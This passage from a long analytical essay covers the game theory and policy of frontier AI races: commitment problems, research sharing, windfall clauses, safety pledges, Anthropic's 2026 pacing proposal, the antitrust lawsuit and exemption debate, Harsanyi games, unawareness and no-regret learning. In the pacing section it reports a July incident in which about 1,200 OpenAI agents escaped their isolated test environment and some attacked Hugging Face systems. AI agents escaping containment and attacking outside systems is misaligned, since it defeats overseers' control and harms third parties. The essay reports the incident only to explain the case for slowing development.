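In the example with three rules, the smaller laboratories would like to promise never to adopt C. The leader has no reason to believe them, because nothing would hold them to the promise once they had a majority. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) used it to explain why a declining state may attack a rising one even though both would prefer a settlement. The rising state cannot credibly promise that it won't exploit its future strength. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) showed that bargaining breaks down when power shifts so far and so fast that the rising side cannot offer enough now to make up for what the other side will lose.

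Suppose two laboratories, a leader and a laggard, share a market worth 10 a year. With a discount factor of 0.9, the market is worth 100 in total. A race would destroy 20 of that and leave each with 40, so both would prefer an equal split worth 50 each. But if the laggard holds back for a year, the leader will pull so far ahead that racing will be worth only 10 to the laggard, and the leader will offer it no more than that from then on. Even if the leader gives up all of this year's 10, the laggard gets only 10 + 0.9 × 10, or 19, by holding back, so it races now for 40.

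If racing would still be worth at least 33 to the laggard in a year, the leader could offer enough to prevent a race. The size of the present gap matters less than how quickly it will grow. A large advance payment would not help, because the laggard could take the money and race anyway.

### Sharing technology to keep a threat alive

In a preliminary draft, *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) propose that the leader share some of its research instead of paying. The laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous line of development and receives other discoveries in return. These keep it from falling too far behind, so it can still resume the race if the leader breaks the agreement.

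In the example, suppose the leader shares enough research to keep racing worth 40 to the laggard, and they split the market equally. If the leader stops sharing and the laggard notices only after a year, the leader gets all 10 of that year's market. By then racing is worth 10 to the laggard and 70 to the leader, so even if a race follows, the leader gets 10 + 0.9 × 70, or 73, compared with 50 for keeping the agreement. If the laggard responds within a month, when racing is still worth 37.5 to it and 42.5 to the leader, the leader gets only about 43. The agreement therefore works best when the leader shares research in small, frequent instalments.

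Stafford and Trager model research as partly random, let each side respond to the other throughout, and include accidents that harm both. When the stakes of reaching transformative AI first are high and smaller advances are also valuable, the two sides can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. A leader that is far ahead doesn't need an agreement, and a laggard that is almost level has too good a chance of winning to want one. They also find that sharing can work even when neither side can perfectly monitor the other, because a leader that hides discoveries usually has to give up selling products based on them.

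Their historical precedent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that give up nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear energy. By their count, about 40 countries could build nuclear weapons and nine have done so. They acknowledge that alliances also explain this restraint and that some scholars blame civilian assistance for spreading weapons technology. Civilian and military uses are probably harder to separate in AI, where the same model may write software and find ways to attack it. If Arbel and Tokson are right that discoveries leak quickly, the laggard's threat remains even without an agreement, but the leader then has little to offer.

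### Pledging the prize

Under a windfall clause, a developer promises before the race ends to donate a large share of any extreme profits to good causes. Bova and colleagues use a parameter *d*, called donation enmity, to measure how much a firm dislikes seeing the money go to those causes. A firm with *d* = 0 considers a donation as good as keeping the money, and a firm with *d* = 1 considers it as bad as a disaster. If firms pledge a share τ of the prize, the clause multiplies the enmity between them by (1 − τ)/(1 − τ*d*) and the value of a safe win by 1 − τ*d*.

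The table applies these formulas to two firms with known capabilities and maximum enmity (*e* = 1). Without a clause, the leader's payoff equals the capability gap, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

| Capability gap | Donation enmity | Pledge needed for full safety | Leader's payoff without the clause | Leader's payoff with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 80% | 0.30 | 0.68 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 29% | 0.80 | 0.88 |
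| 0.3 | 0.9 | 96% | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 71% | 0.80 | 0.36 |

In the first two rows, giving away part of the prize makes the leader better off because it no longer has to cut corners to win. The leader gains most when the gap is small, which fits Bova and colleagues' finding that the clause is most attractive when competition is most dangerous. In the last two rows, the leader would refuse the clause because it cares too little about the causes.

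Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause should take effect only if every competitor signs, so that no firm has to bear it alone. They also find that firms which sign before they know who is ahead would rarely want to withdraw after finding out. But the payment comes due when the winner is most powerful, and the lawyers and researchers who proposed the clause in 2020 worried that a firm that powerful could obstruct the courts. Bova and colleagues reply that firms have a lot to gain from making the promise credible, but once the race is over, the winner has an interest in not paying.

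### Pledges with penalties

In *Voluntary Safety Commitments Provide an Escape from Over-regulation in AI Development* (2022), Han and three colleagues model developers who choose whether to pledge safe behaviour. Other developers or an institution then punish only those who break a pledge. This arrangement improved social welfare throughout their model of a race with a near finish, whereas punishing all risky behaviour sometimes reduced it.

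The near-finish race in the second section shows why. Unsafe developers work 1.5 times as fast, and two safe developers get 0.5 each. Suppose the penalty is 0.8 and a pledge binds only if the rival signs too. These are the payoffs to each developer:

| Chance of a setback from unsafe work | No penalty | Penalty for all unsafe work | Penalty only for breaking a pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
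| 20% | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Both developers gain by signing a pledge when the danger is high, but they do better without one when it is low, so they don't sign. A regulator who doesn't know how dangerous the technology is could leave the decision to developers who do. But developers would also refuse to sign when taking the risk was profitable for them and outsiders bore most of it.

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes an intermediary that helps laboratories share computing power, data and designs. Such deals bring AGI closer, so the intermediary charges a fee equal to the expected harm from the acceleration and spends it on alignment research. Participation is voluntary, but Kapelko expects laboratories to join because finding and verifying partners on their own is expensive.

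Kapelko proves that enough safety research would close the "suicide region" in Tan's model, where firms deploy even though they expect a loss, but only if the research does not also speed up capabilities and the loser gets part of the prize. With an investment of 8 and a disaster cost of 100, as in the earlier example, the region closes once AGI is 94% safe if the loser gets 30% of the prize, and once it is 99% safe if the loser gets 10%.

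### A company's promise to itself

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once included a promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The company replaced the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. No rival or regulator had a vote on this change. The change is unsurprising in a model where pausing alone means falling behind, because such a promise puts the company that made it at the greatest disadvantage when the race is closest.

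A developer gives up less by promising to slow down only if others do. A Lawfare article quotes a market-leading developer that expected to slow or pause if others near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner". But two companies can both make this promise and keep racing, each waiting for the other to slow first, so they still need some way to start slowing down together.

### The pacing proposal of September 2026

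On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that safety work needed time to keep pace. He also cited a July incident in which, according to the law firm Holland & Knight, about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped their isolated environment during a test and hundreds of them attacked systems belonging to the company Hugging Face.

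Amodei did not propose to halt training. His plan had three steps:

- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this step alone.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

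According to Holland & Knight, the second step might require safety checks before further development of a model that could, for example, exploit software vulnerabilities at a certain rate. Companies might also limit computing power, the structure of training runs, or the use of AI to improve AI. Amodei acknowledged that some of this was "legally challenging". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), he thought the government did not need to join the companies' discussions but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

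Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day. Sam Altman said OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reported. But he did not think companies needed to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation before starting work on safety.

Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces a reply in which David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, told Anthropic and OpenAI to "go ahead" and slow the frontier. He said the two companies had a duopoly there and didn't need anyone's permission. He added that they had a commercial reason to slow down, since customers want reliable products and a damaging cyberattack would expose the companies to huge claims.

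Whether Sacks is right depends on the game. If pacing is a company's best choice whatever its rival does, the company needs no agreement. In a coordination game, each company needs to be confident that the other will slow down too, and the obvious way to get that confidence is to talk. Even then, embedded evaluators might make a formal agreement unnecessary by providing the visibility that supports pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The evaluators would have to publish information about speed, and a court might still treat a series of public promises as an agreement.

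### Whether slowing down together was legal

On 18 September, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini made that argument in a lawsuit against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They sued in the federal court for the Northern District of California on behalf of a proposed nationwide class, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow development and so reduced the value of paid subscriptions. According to the Los Angeles Times, they said that most of the coordination took place on 12 September, through Amodei's essay and the public replies.

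Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that the plaintiffs accepted that AI development should slow for safety's sake but objected to a "shortcut" that replaced each company's own responsibility with collective restraint. They traced the coordination to July, when leading laboratories signed a statement about the competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Business Standard's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, SpaceXAI face lawsuit over 'AI slowdown pact'* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs would not object if the companies asked Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

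The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat an agreement whose sole purpose is to restrict output as illegal per se, meaning that no justification can make it lawful. They judge other collaborations by the rule of reason, weighing benefits to competition against harm. Holland & Knight think a court could classify pacing as an output restriction and that the choice between the two tests would decide the case. They expect an agreement to fund safety research jointly, with each company setting its own timetable, to look very different from an agreement to slow capabilities.

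Safety may not count as a benefit even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument. According to one contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), this decision arguably prevents courts from weighing safety against lost competition.

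Doubt about the law can stop an agreement that would turn out to be legal. Suppose two companies expect each other to race. Each would get a payoff of 2 from racing and 4 from an agreement to pace. If a court would later impose a penalty of 8 on each company with probability *q*, signing is worth 4 − 8*q* to each, so they sign only if *q* is below 25%. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warned before the dispute that the risk of antitrust scrutiny could deter even demonstrably beneficial cooperation.

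### The dispute over an exemption

By early October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, called the bid "moat-digging" and suspected the companies of seeking protection from new competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse.

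Other officials thought an exemption was unnecessary. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, as saying that the law does not prohibit legitimate safety and security work. Stanley Woodward, who now heads the division, offered to meet any laboratory with a concern. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller also argued that existing law leaves more room for collective safety work than the debate suggested.

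These assurances cover some kinds of cooperation more clearly than others. Woodward pointed to a 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity, in which the FTC and the Justice Department said companies could usually share technical information about threats. As Mondaq notes, that statement does not settle whether competitors may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. Companies may therefore need an exemption to agree on a pace of development, even if they need none to test each other's models.

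In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce published the views of a group of antitrust experts. Most opposed an exemption but wanted the agencies to give guidance, perhaps by reviewing a specific plan in advance. One warned that industries had often used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another preferred guidance because an agency can withdraw it more easily than Congress can repeal a law.

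The example of rules A, B and C helps explain that preference. An official who fears that a narrow exemption will grow into a broad one is in the same position as the leader who expects C to replace B. If the official can return to A at any time, trying B carries little risk. But guidance that can be withdrawn at any time is less useful to the companies, which could lose their protection after slowing down. Agency guidance also does not stop private plaintiffs from suing, as they did in the September case.

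### Safety and the interests of incumbents

Amodei's case for pacing depends on what companies would do with the extra time. He wrote that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to show the problems researchers needed to study. Current models do show them, and he believed that one or two more years of alignment work before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. A coordinated slowdown would also spare each company the commercial loss of slowing alone.

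Critics answered that the companies proposing the rules would profit from them. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that only large, established firms could afford to comply, and points to financial and personal ties between Anthropic and METR, which Amodei suggested as evaluator. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial racing is dangerous but objects that Amodei's company is winning the race and should not set the pace.

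In an archived post published by The Code, Anthropic's side replies that the company tries to make proposals that slow frontier developers and favour smaller competitors. They cite California's SB 53, which exempts companies below a threshold of $500 million, and say that Anthropic wants pacing to restrict only the best models. Such a rule would let followers catch up, whereas requiring an expensive audit of every developer would help keep them out. Whether the charge of capture holds therefore depends on details that the September proposal left open.

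A rule that benefits incumbents may still reduce danger. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, having fewer competitors both lowers risk and improves the prospects of those that remain, so a rule that reduces their number could serve both safety and profit. A company's support for such a rule would then be weak evidence of its motives. Actions that burden only the company are better evidence. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) considers the embedded evaluators credible for this reason, since they require the company to spend money and give up secrecy, while the second and third steps would also restrict competitors.

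### From a waiver to a speed limit

At the end of November, Amodei emphasized legislation more. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. According to the summary in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), the law would let a government block internal training as well as commercial release if the risk was unacceptable.

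A law would avoid much of the antitrust problem, because companies can obey the same statute without making an agreement with each other. It would also bind companies that refused to cooperate. But the government would have to consent, and its president had dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe as a "hoax". The White House Accord he signed in September set no speed limit.

Anthropic meanwhile took some steps alone. It had begun working with embedded evaluators, and Amodei announced that it had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. The delay weakens Anthropic's competitive position if rivals continue at full speed. Still, six weeks is a small part of the one or two years that Amodei thought would make a large difference, and a short delay hurts a company less if it has a lead.

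An American law would not bind Chinese developers. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* compares Amodei's September essay to the world that Roussel and colleagues call Subversion, in which the leader pauses and the trailing state races. Amodei wanted export controls on chips to keep China from catching up, but the article replies that in the model, Subversion ends when the trailing state comes to fear a catastrophe more, not when its supply of chips falls.

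It also doubts that outsiders could verify a limit on self-improvement. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests because other countries could not reliably detect them from a distance. From outside, a data centre where an AI system is training its successor looks the same as one where it is answering users' questions. Evaluators inside American companies could tell the difference, but a treaty with China would need evaluators inside Chinese companies too.

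## Whether every change can be written into a larger fixed game

A new law changes a game only if the modeller left the law out. In the earlier example of a firm that expects a rule to arrive at a known rate, the rule was part of the game from the start. A defender of ordinary game theory can treat every other change the same way. A new competitor, a lobbying campaign or a change of government becomes a branch of a larger game whose rules never change. If this always works, an AI race is a fully specified game like chess, although a much larger one.

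The argument needs four premises:

- Somebody can list every change that could happen.
- The players assign each change a probability.
- The enlarged game is common knowledge.
- The equilibria of the enlarged game say something definite about what the players will do.

### Harsanyi's lottery

The main support for the argument comes from the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose lab A doesn't know lab B's payoffs. A's best choice depends on what it believes about those payoffs, what it thinks B believes about A's payoffs, what it thinks B believes about A's beliefs, and so on. Harsanyi's *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (1967) replaced this endless series with an imaginary lottery. Before play begins, the lottery assigns each player one of several possible types, which determines the player's payoffs and its beliefs about the others. All the players know the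 odds of the lottery, but each sees only its own type. Not knowing the rules then becomes like not knowing an opponent's cards in poker.

The coordination game from the first section can serve as an example. In that game, a lab should pace if it thinks its rival will pace with a probability above one half. Suppose B is either cautious, with the payoffs of that game, or driven, with the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, in which case it always races. A has the coordination payoffs for certain, but it is either trusting or wary, depending on what it has heard about B. Both labs know these odds:

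| | B is cautious | B is driven |
|---|---|---|
| A is trusting | 40% | 10% |
| A is wary | 20% | 30% |

Every belief follows from these four numbers. A trusting A thinks B is cautious with probability 40/50, or 80%, and a wary A thinks so with probability 20/50, or 40%. A cautious B thinks A is trusting with probability 40/60, or 67%. In one equilibrium, a trusting A and a cautious B pace, while a wary A and a driven B race. Both types that pace think their rival is more likely than not to pace, but a wary A does not. As a result, in 20% of cases a wary A races against a cautious B, although both would have preferred to pace together.

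Harsanyi's example is a price war between two firms that are unsure of each other's costs and finances. In his model, two random draws determine the firms' circumstances, and two more determine how much each firm learns about the other.

The method also covers uncertainty about which moves a player has. If A isn't sure whether B can copy its model, the modeller lists copying among B's moves in every case, but gives a type of B that can't copy such a low payoff for copying that it would never try.

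### Possibilities nobody has listed

This works only if A has thought of copying. Harsanyi's list of a player's moves contains everything the player can do and everything anyone thinks it might be able to do. He assumes that all the players know the combined list and argues that this loses no generality. But if only B has thought of copying, assuming that A knows the list means assuming that A has thought of it too.

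The economist G. L. S. Shackle complained in 1972 that game theory eliminates surprise, because it assumes that each player "knows everything that can happen". Schipper (2021), in *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness*, quotes the complaint and tries to answer it.

One answer is to add a catch-all move, which lets a lab allow for "something else" without knowing what it might be. Halpern and Rêgo (2007), in *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players*, call this a virtual move and compare it to the way a chess program searches to a certain depth and then scores the position it has reached. A catch-all can change behaviour. For example, a country that suspects its enemy has some unknown technology may be readier to make peace.

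The difficulty is choosing a payoff for "something else." Suppose pacing has a payoff of 4, and racing has a payoff of 6 unless "something else" happens, which A thinks is 20% likely. A should race if the payoff for "something else" is above −4 and pace if it is below −4. By definition, A has no information about which is true. Schipper also assumes such payoffs without explaining where they come from.

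Halpern and Rêgo also proved a theorem that helps the defender more. Any game whose players are unaware of some moves corresponds to an ordinary game with matching equilibria. In the ordinary game, chance first selects one of the views of the game that someone might hold, and each player is treated as a different player under each view. For example, A counts as one player if it has thought of copying and as another if it hasn't.

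The larger fixed game exists, but a modeller can write it down only if they already know every move. A historian may know them all after a race is over, but nobody does while it is under way.

### Disagreement about the odds

Suppose two labs have the same evidence and know each other's opinions, but one puts the chance of disaster at 10% and the other at 50%. No shared lottery could produce these beliefs, because labs that started with the same odds and saw the same evidence would reach the same figure. *Games with Incomplete Information Played by ‘Bayesian’ Players, Part III* calls games with such beliefs inconsistent. Harsanyi recommended using a model with a shared lottery unless there was a special reason not to, but he showed that his theory extends to inconsistent games.

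The extension is possible because a lab can work out its best reply given its own beliefs, whether or not they are consistent with its rival's. In the MIT lecture notes *Bayesian Games*, Manea gives every type its own beliefs and treats the shared lottery, which economists call a common prior, as an optional property of a game. Without a common prior, the modeller has to specify each lab's beliefs separately, and the result can depend heavily on them, as it did when the optimist and the pessimist disagreed about the hazard.

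A common prior is also hard to interpret in this setting. The abstract of *Joint Coherence in Games of Incomplete Information* describes it as if someone had picked the players at random from populations in which the proportions of each type are common knowledge. An insurer may know roughly what share of its customers are careless drivers, but there is no comparable population of frontier AI labs from which to estimate the proportion of each type.

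Players may not have a single probability for what a rival will do. Kajii and Ui (2004), in *Incomplete Information Games with Multiple Priors*, let each player hold a set of probabilities and judge each action by the most pessimistic of them. Suppose a lab in the coordination game thinks its rival will pace with a probability between 40% and 80%. At 40%, the most pessimistic case, pacing is worth 2.2 and racing is worth 2.4, so the lab races. It would have paced if it had used the midpoint of 60%.

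The theory can therefore be used even when players disagree about the odds, and to some extent when the odds are not exact. But it is then much less useful for predicting what players will do before someone has measured their beliefs.

### Rules about changing the rules

Harsanyi's players don't know each other's types, but they all know the lottery that assigns them. Battigalli (2023), in *General Bayesian Games and Equilibrium*, says that the theorist informally assumes the whole situation to be commonly known. Harsanyi's approach therefore still requires common knowledge, but of the lottery rather than of the types.

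Those who think every change can be written into a larger fixed game have a good reply to objections about beliefs. Mertens and Zamir (1985), in *Formulation of Bayesian analysis for games with incomplete information*, formally modeled the endless series of players' beliefs about each other's beliefs and proved that a game of Harsanyi's kind can represent the whole series. They also showed that a game with finitely many states can approximate any such game.

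This theorem doesn't address the separate regress of rules, which arises because people can change the rules at each of Ostrom's levels, including the top one. A defender of the fixed-game view can include the current rulebook in the state of the game, so that voting on a rule is a move like any other. This works for Nomic as long as the players agree on what the rulebook permits, but when they disagree, nobody knows the state for certain.

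The defender can then describe the game by what people are physically able to do, such as signing an order, disconnecting a data centre or ignoring a court. Nobody can repeal these abilities by vote, so the regress stops. A law becomes a prediction about how officials and companies will respond to each other, which is close to Aoki's view of institutions as equilibria. But the list of physical acts is far longer than the list of laws and includes acts that nobody has thought of, so the problem of unlisted possibilities returns.

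A more modest reply is to stop enlarging the game at a level of rules that is unlikely to change during the race. Suppose that in any year a cap has a 20% chance of changing, the procedure for setting caps has a 5% chance, and the constitution behind the procedure has a 1% chance. Over five years, the chances of at least one change are 67%, 23% and 5%. If a model holds only the constitution fixed, that assumption has a 95% chance of remaining true for all five years. That is good enough for many purposes, but not if the rare change would decide the race, such as a government seizing the labs in an emergency.

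### Too many equilibria

Harsanyi warned that writing down the whole game is "only a partial answer", because someone still has to say how people will play it. This is a serious problem in long games.

The best-known result is the folk theorem, which concerns games that players repeat indefinitely. If the players are patient enough, any average payoffs they could produce by some pattern of play can arise in equilibrium, provided each player gets more than it could guarantee itself whatever the others did. The players keep to the pattern because anyone who departed from it would do worse afterwards.

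In the repeated prisoner's dilemma from the section on endings, both developers get 3 from pacing together and 1 from racing together, and a lone racer gets 5 while its rival gets 0. Each developer can guarantee itself 1 by always racing. With a 10% chance of stopping after each round, all of these patterns are equilibria if both developers respond to any departure by racing forever:

| Pattern | A's average payoff | B's average payoff | Rounds in which someone races |
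|---|---|---|---|
| Both always pace | 3 | 3 | None |
| A races every third round, B always paces | 3.67 | 2 | One third |
| They take turns racing | 2.5 | 2.5 | All |
| Both always race | 1 | 1 | All |

The share of rounds in which someone races can be anything from none to all, so the theory alone gives no information about how dangerous this race will be.

The defender can reduce the number of equilibria by considering only Markov perfect ones, which leaves mutual racing as the only pattern from this table that survives. But that prediction is definite only because the modeller has ruled out threats and promises based on past conduct. A better reply is that a theory with many equilibria can still exclude some outcomes. For example, a regulator could rely on Fudenberg and Koh's upper limit on the chance of disaster, where it applies, without knowing which equilibrium the firms would reach.

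### Two labs with different pictures

The complete list is the hardest of the four premises to defend, and several groups of researchers have built models that don't require it.

Lab A is deciding whether to race or pace. It believes that racing pays 6 and pacing pays 4. It has never occurred to A that its rival, B, might publish its own model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone could run the model for free. B has thought of this. B's payoffs are invented:

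| Course of play | A's payoff | B's payoff | Has A thought of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A paces | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| A races, B keeps its weights private | 6 | 2 | Yes |
| A races, B publishes its weights | 2 | 3 | No |

A compares a payoff of 6 with a payoff of 4 and races. B compares 3 with 2 and publishes. A ends up with 2, although it made no mistake in its reasoning.

The oldest of these models is the hypergame, which the operational researcher Peter Bennett developed in the late 1970s. In a hypergame, each player has a separate game with its own list of players, list of actions and ranking of outcomes (*A Survey on Hypergame Theory*, 2025). The analyst needs only an order of preference, not exact payoffs. In the example, A's game has the first two rows of the table and B's has all three.

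Bennett's main case was the fall of France in 1940. According to *Hypergame Rationalisability* (2025), the French High Command saw two options, reinforcing the Maginot line or the north. The main German attack came between those two areas, through the Ardennes. Bennett called such a result a strategic surprise.

An analyst solves a hypergame by working out what each player would do in the game it sees, then combining the answers. *Hypergames and Cyber-Physical Security for Control Systems* (2018) distinguishes two levels. In a first-level hypergame, the players see different games and don't realise it. In a second-level hypergame, at least one player realises this and can take advantage of it. B is in that position if it knows that A has overlooked publication.

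Misperceptions can last, because a player may see nothing that contradicts them. They can also be helpful. *Hypergame Rationalisability* includes versions of the prisoner's dilemma in which each player thinks the other cares about more than its own payoff, so both prefer to cooperate.

### Games with unawareness

Hypergames allow players to be wrong about the game in any way. In the 2000s, economists and computer scientists began to study the narrower case in which a player's understanding of the game is correct but incomplete.

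Halpern and Rêgo report that the economist Yossi Feinberg described each player by a list of the moves and players it is aware of, those it is aware that others are aware of, and so on. Their own model uses a collection of game trees, one for the modeller and one for each view of the game a player might have. For every point in every tree, it specifies which tree the player moving there believes is the real one. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper ordered the trees from poorer to richer, with poorer trees formed by removing branches from richer ones. In the example, play takes place in the tree with all three rows, while A has in mind the tree with two.

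A can't plan for a contingency it has never thought of, so these models require a different idea of a strategy. Halpern and Rêgo give each player a separate strategy for each picture of the game it might come to have. In their generalised Nash equilibrium, each of these strategies is a best reply within its own picture. They proved that every game of this kind has at least one such equilibrium.

A lab's beliefs about what its rival has overlooked can matter as much as its own oversights. Suppose A knows about publication but suspects that B hasn't thought of it. If A thinks B is unaware with probability *p*, racing is worth 6*p* + 2(1 − *p*) to A, which exceeds 4 when *p* is above one half. So A may race even if both labs are aware of every move. Halpern and Rêgo reach a similar cutoff in their main example.

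### What happens after the surprise

The example has an equilibrium in Halpern and Rêgo's sense, with A racing and B publishing. Schipper objects to calling this an equilibrium. Economists usually think of an equilibrium as a state that play settles into, but this one cannot last, because A knows about publication as soon as B publishes.

Suppose the labs face the same choice with their next generation of models. A now compares payoffs of 2 and 4 and paces, so both labs get 4. Neither lab discovers anything new in this second round, and they can go on in the same way indefinitely. Schipper calls a game self-confirming when rational play in it brings no further discoveries.

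He distinguishes learning, in which a player rules out possibilities, from discovery, in which a player adds them. In the example, A had not considered publication. If it had, and had thought publication 10% likely, racing would have been worth 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 2, or 5.6, so A would still have raced and might still have ended up with 2. But beforehand, it would have given up as much as 0.4 for a binding promise from B not to publish, whereas an A that had never thought of publication would have given up nothing.

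B would have gained by warning A, because B gets 4 when A paces and only 3 when B publishes. If publishing were worth 5 to B, it would have done better not to warn A.

Discovery can also stop too early. Suppose A would offer B a partnership worth 7 to A and 5 to B if B kept its weights private, but B doesn't know this. B publishes in the first round because it expects 3 from publishing and 2 from keeping the weights private, so it never receives the offer. From then on A expects B to publish, so A paces, and the labs get 4 each forever, although 7 and 5 were available. Schipper has an example with this structure, and he notes that the player who knows about the better result has every reason to mention it, but the game as written gives that player no way to do so.

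Schipper proved that every process of discovery eventually reaches a self-confirming game. His proof assumes that the set of possible moves is finite and that players never forget, so their awareness can only grow and must at some point stop growing. AI research keeps producing new methods, so a race may end long before the discoveries run out. The model also assumes that players know their own payoff at the end of each round. Schipper mentions Wilhelm Röntgen, who discovered X-rays without realising at first that they were harmful. A lab could likewise discover a new way to train models years before it knew what harm the method could do.

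The whole process can be written as a larger fixed game, using Shapley's stochastic games. Each state is a set of pictures of the game, and play moves the labs from one state to the next. But Schipper insists that this larger game is only a tool for the analyst. If lab A could plan its moves across all the states, it would already know everything it was supposed to discover.

### Low regret without a complete game

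Another approach requires no list of possible changes and no probabilities. A lab repeatedly makes the same kind of choice, and the payoffs may change in any way between rounds. The lab aims to do almost as well as it would have done by always taking the single action that turns out best in hindsight. Its regret is the total payoff that action would have earned minus the total the lab received.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Total |
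|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from pacing | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Payoff from racing | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 14 |
| What the lab does | Paces | Races | Races | Paces | |
| What the lab gets | 4 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 15 |

The lab would have got 16 by always pacing, so its regret is 1. It would have got 20 if it had foreseen every change, but regret isn't measured against that total.

The lab can keep regret low with a simple method: it gives each action a weight and chooses at random in proportion to the weights. After each round, it raises every action's weight according to the payoff that action gave or would have given. With two actions, payoffs between 0 and 1 and *T* rounds, adjusting the weights at a suitable rate keeps expected regret below about 0.59√*T*. That is at most 0.19 per round over ten rounds, 0.06 over a hundred and 0.006 over ten thousand. The limit holds even if an opponent who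 knows the method chooses the payoffs, as long as the opponent can't predict the lab's random choices.

Researchers have tried to guarantee more than this. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *No-Regret Learning in Time-Varying Zero-Sum Games*, study two players with strictly opposed interests whose payoff table changes over time and may be changed by an adversary. Besides ordinary regret, they measure the difference between a player's total payoff and what it would have received under perfect play in each round's game. Their algorithm's guarantees on both measures depend on how much the table changes. Duvocelle, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2018), in *Learning in Time-Varying Games*, also allow players whose interests are not strictly opposed. They show that, in games that meet strict mathematical conditions, play converges to a Nash equilibrium if the game settles down and otherwise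 stays close to the moving equilibrium. *On the Convergence of No-Regret Learning Dynamics in Time-Varying Games* (2023) points out that most of the classical theory assumes the game stays the same.

Labs can have low regret and still do badly. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma above, racing gives a lab a payoff at least 1 higher than pacing in every round, whatever the rival does. Each round of pacing therefore adds at least 1 to a lab's regret compared with always racing. Two labs that keep their regret low will race in almost every round and get about 1 each per round, when they could have had 3 by both pacing. The regret calculation holds the rival's moves fixed, so it leaves out the possibility that the rival would have paced too if the lab had.

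An irreversible disaster exposes the same weakness. Suppose pacing yields 4 a round, while racing yields 6 in each of the first four rounds but causes a disaster in the fifth, with a payoff of −20 and zero in every later round, whatever the lab does. A lab that races throughout gets 24 − 20, or 4, from the first five rounds, while pacing would have yielded 20, so the lab's regret is 16. The regret then stops growing, and after a thousand rounds it averages only 0.016 a round, which looks excellent. But if pacing would have prevented the disaster, the lab is almost 4,000 worse off than if it had paced.

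The guarantee doesn't offer much protection before the disaster either. The limit on regret is proportional to the gap between the best and worst payoffs. If a possible disaster makes that gap 1,000, the limit over a hundred rounds is about 59 a round, far more than a lab in this example could earn in any round. The method also depends on trying an action, seeing the result and adjusting. It suits decisions that a lab makes often and can reverse, such as how to divide its testing budget among monthly releases. A lab deciding whether to train a system that might cause a catastrophe has to judge the danger before the first attempt.

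## How people and language models behave in open-ended races

Researchers have used two methods to test how people behave in AI races. Some put participants into a race with fixed rules and an unpredictable ending. Others run role-playing games in which players may propose any move and an umpire decides what happens.

### A laboratory race with a hidden ending

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han turned the race model of Han and colleagues into an online game for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Each participant played a company racing against one other participant, whom the software picked at random. In every round, both chose at the same time between safe development and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps instead of 1 and also earned more points:

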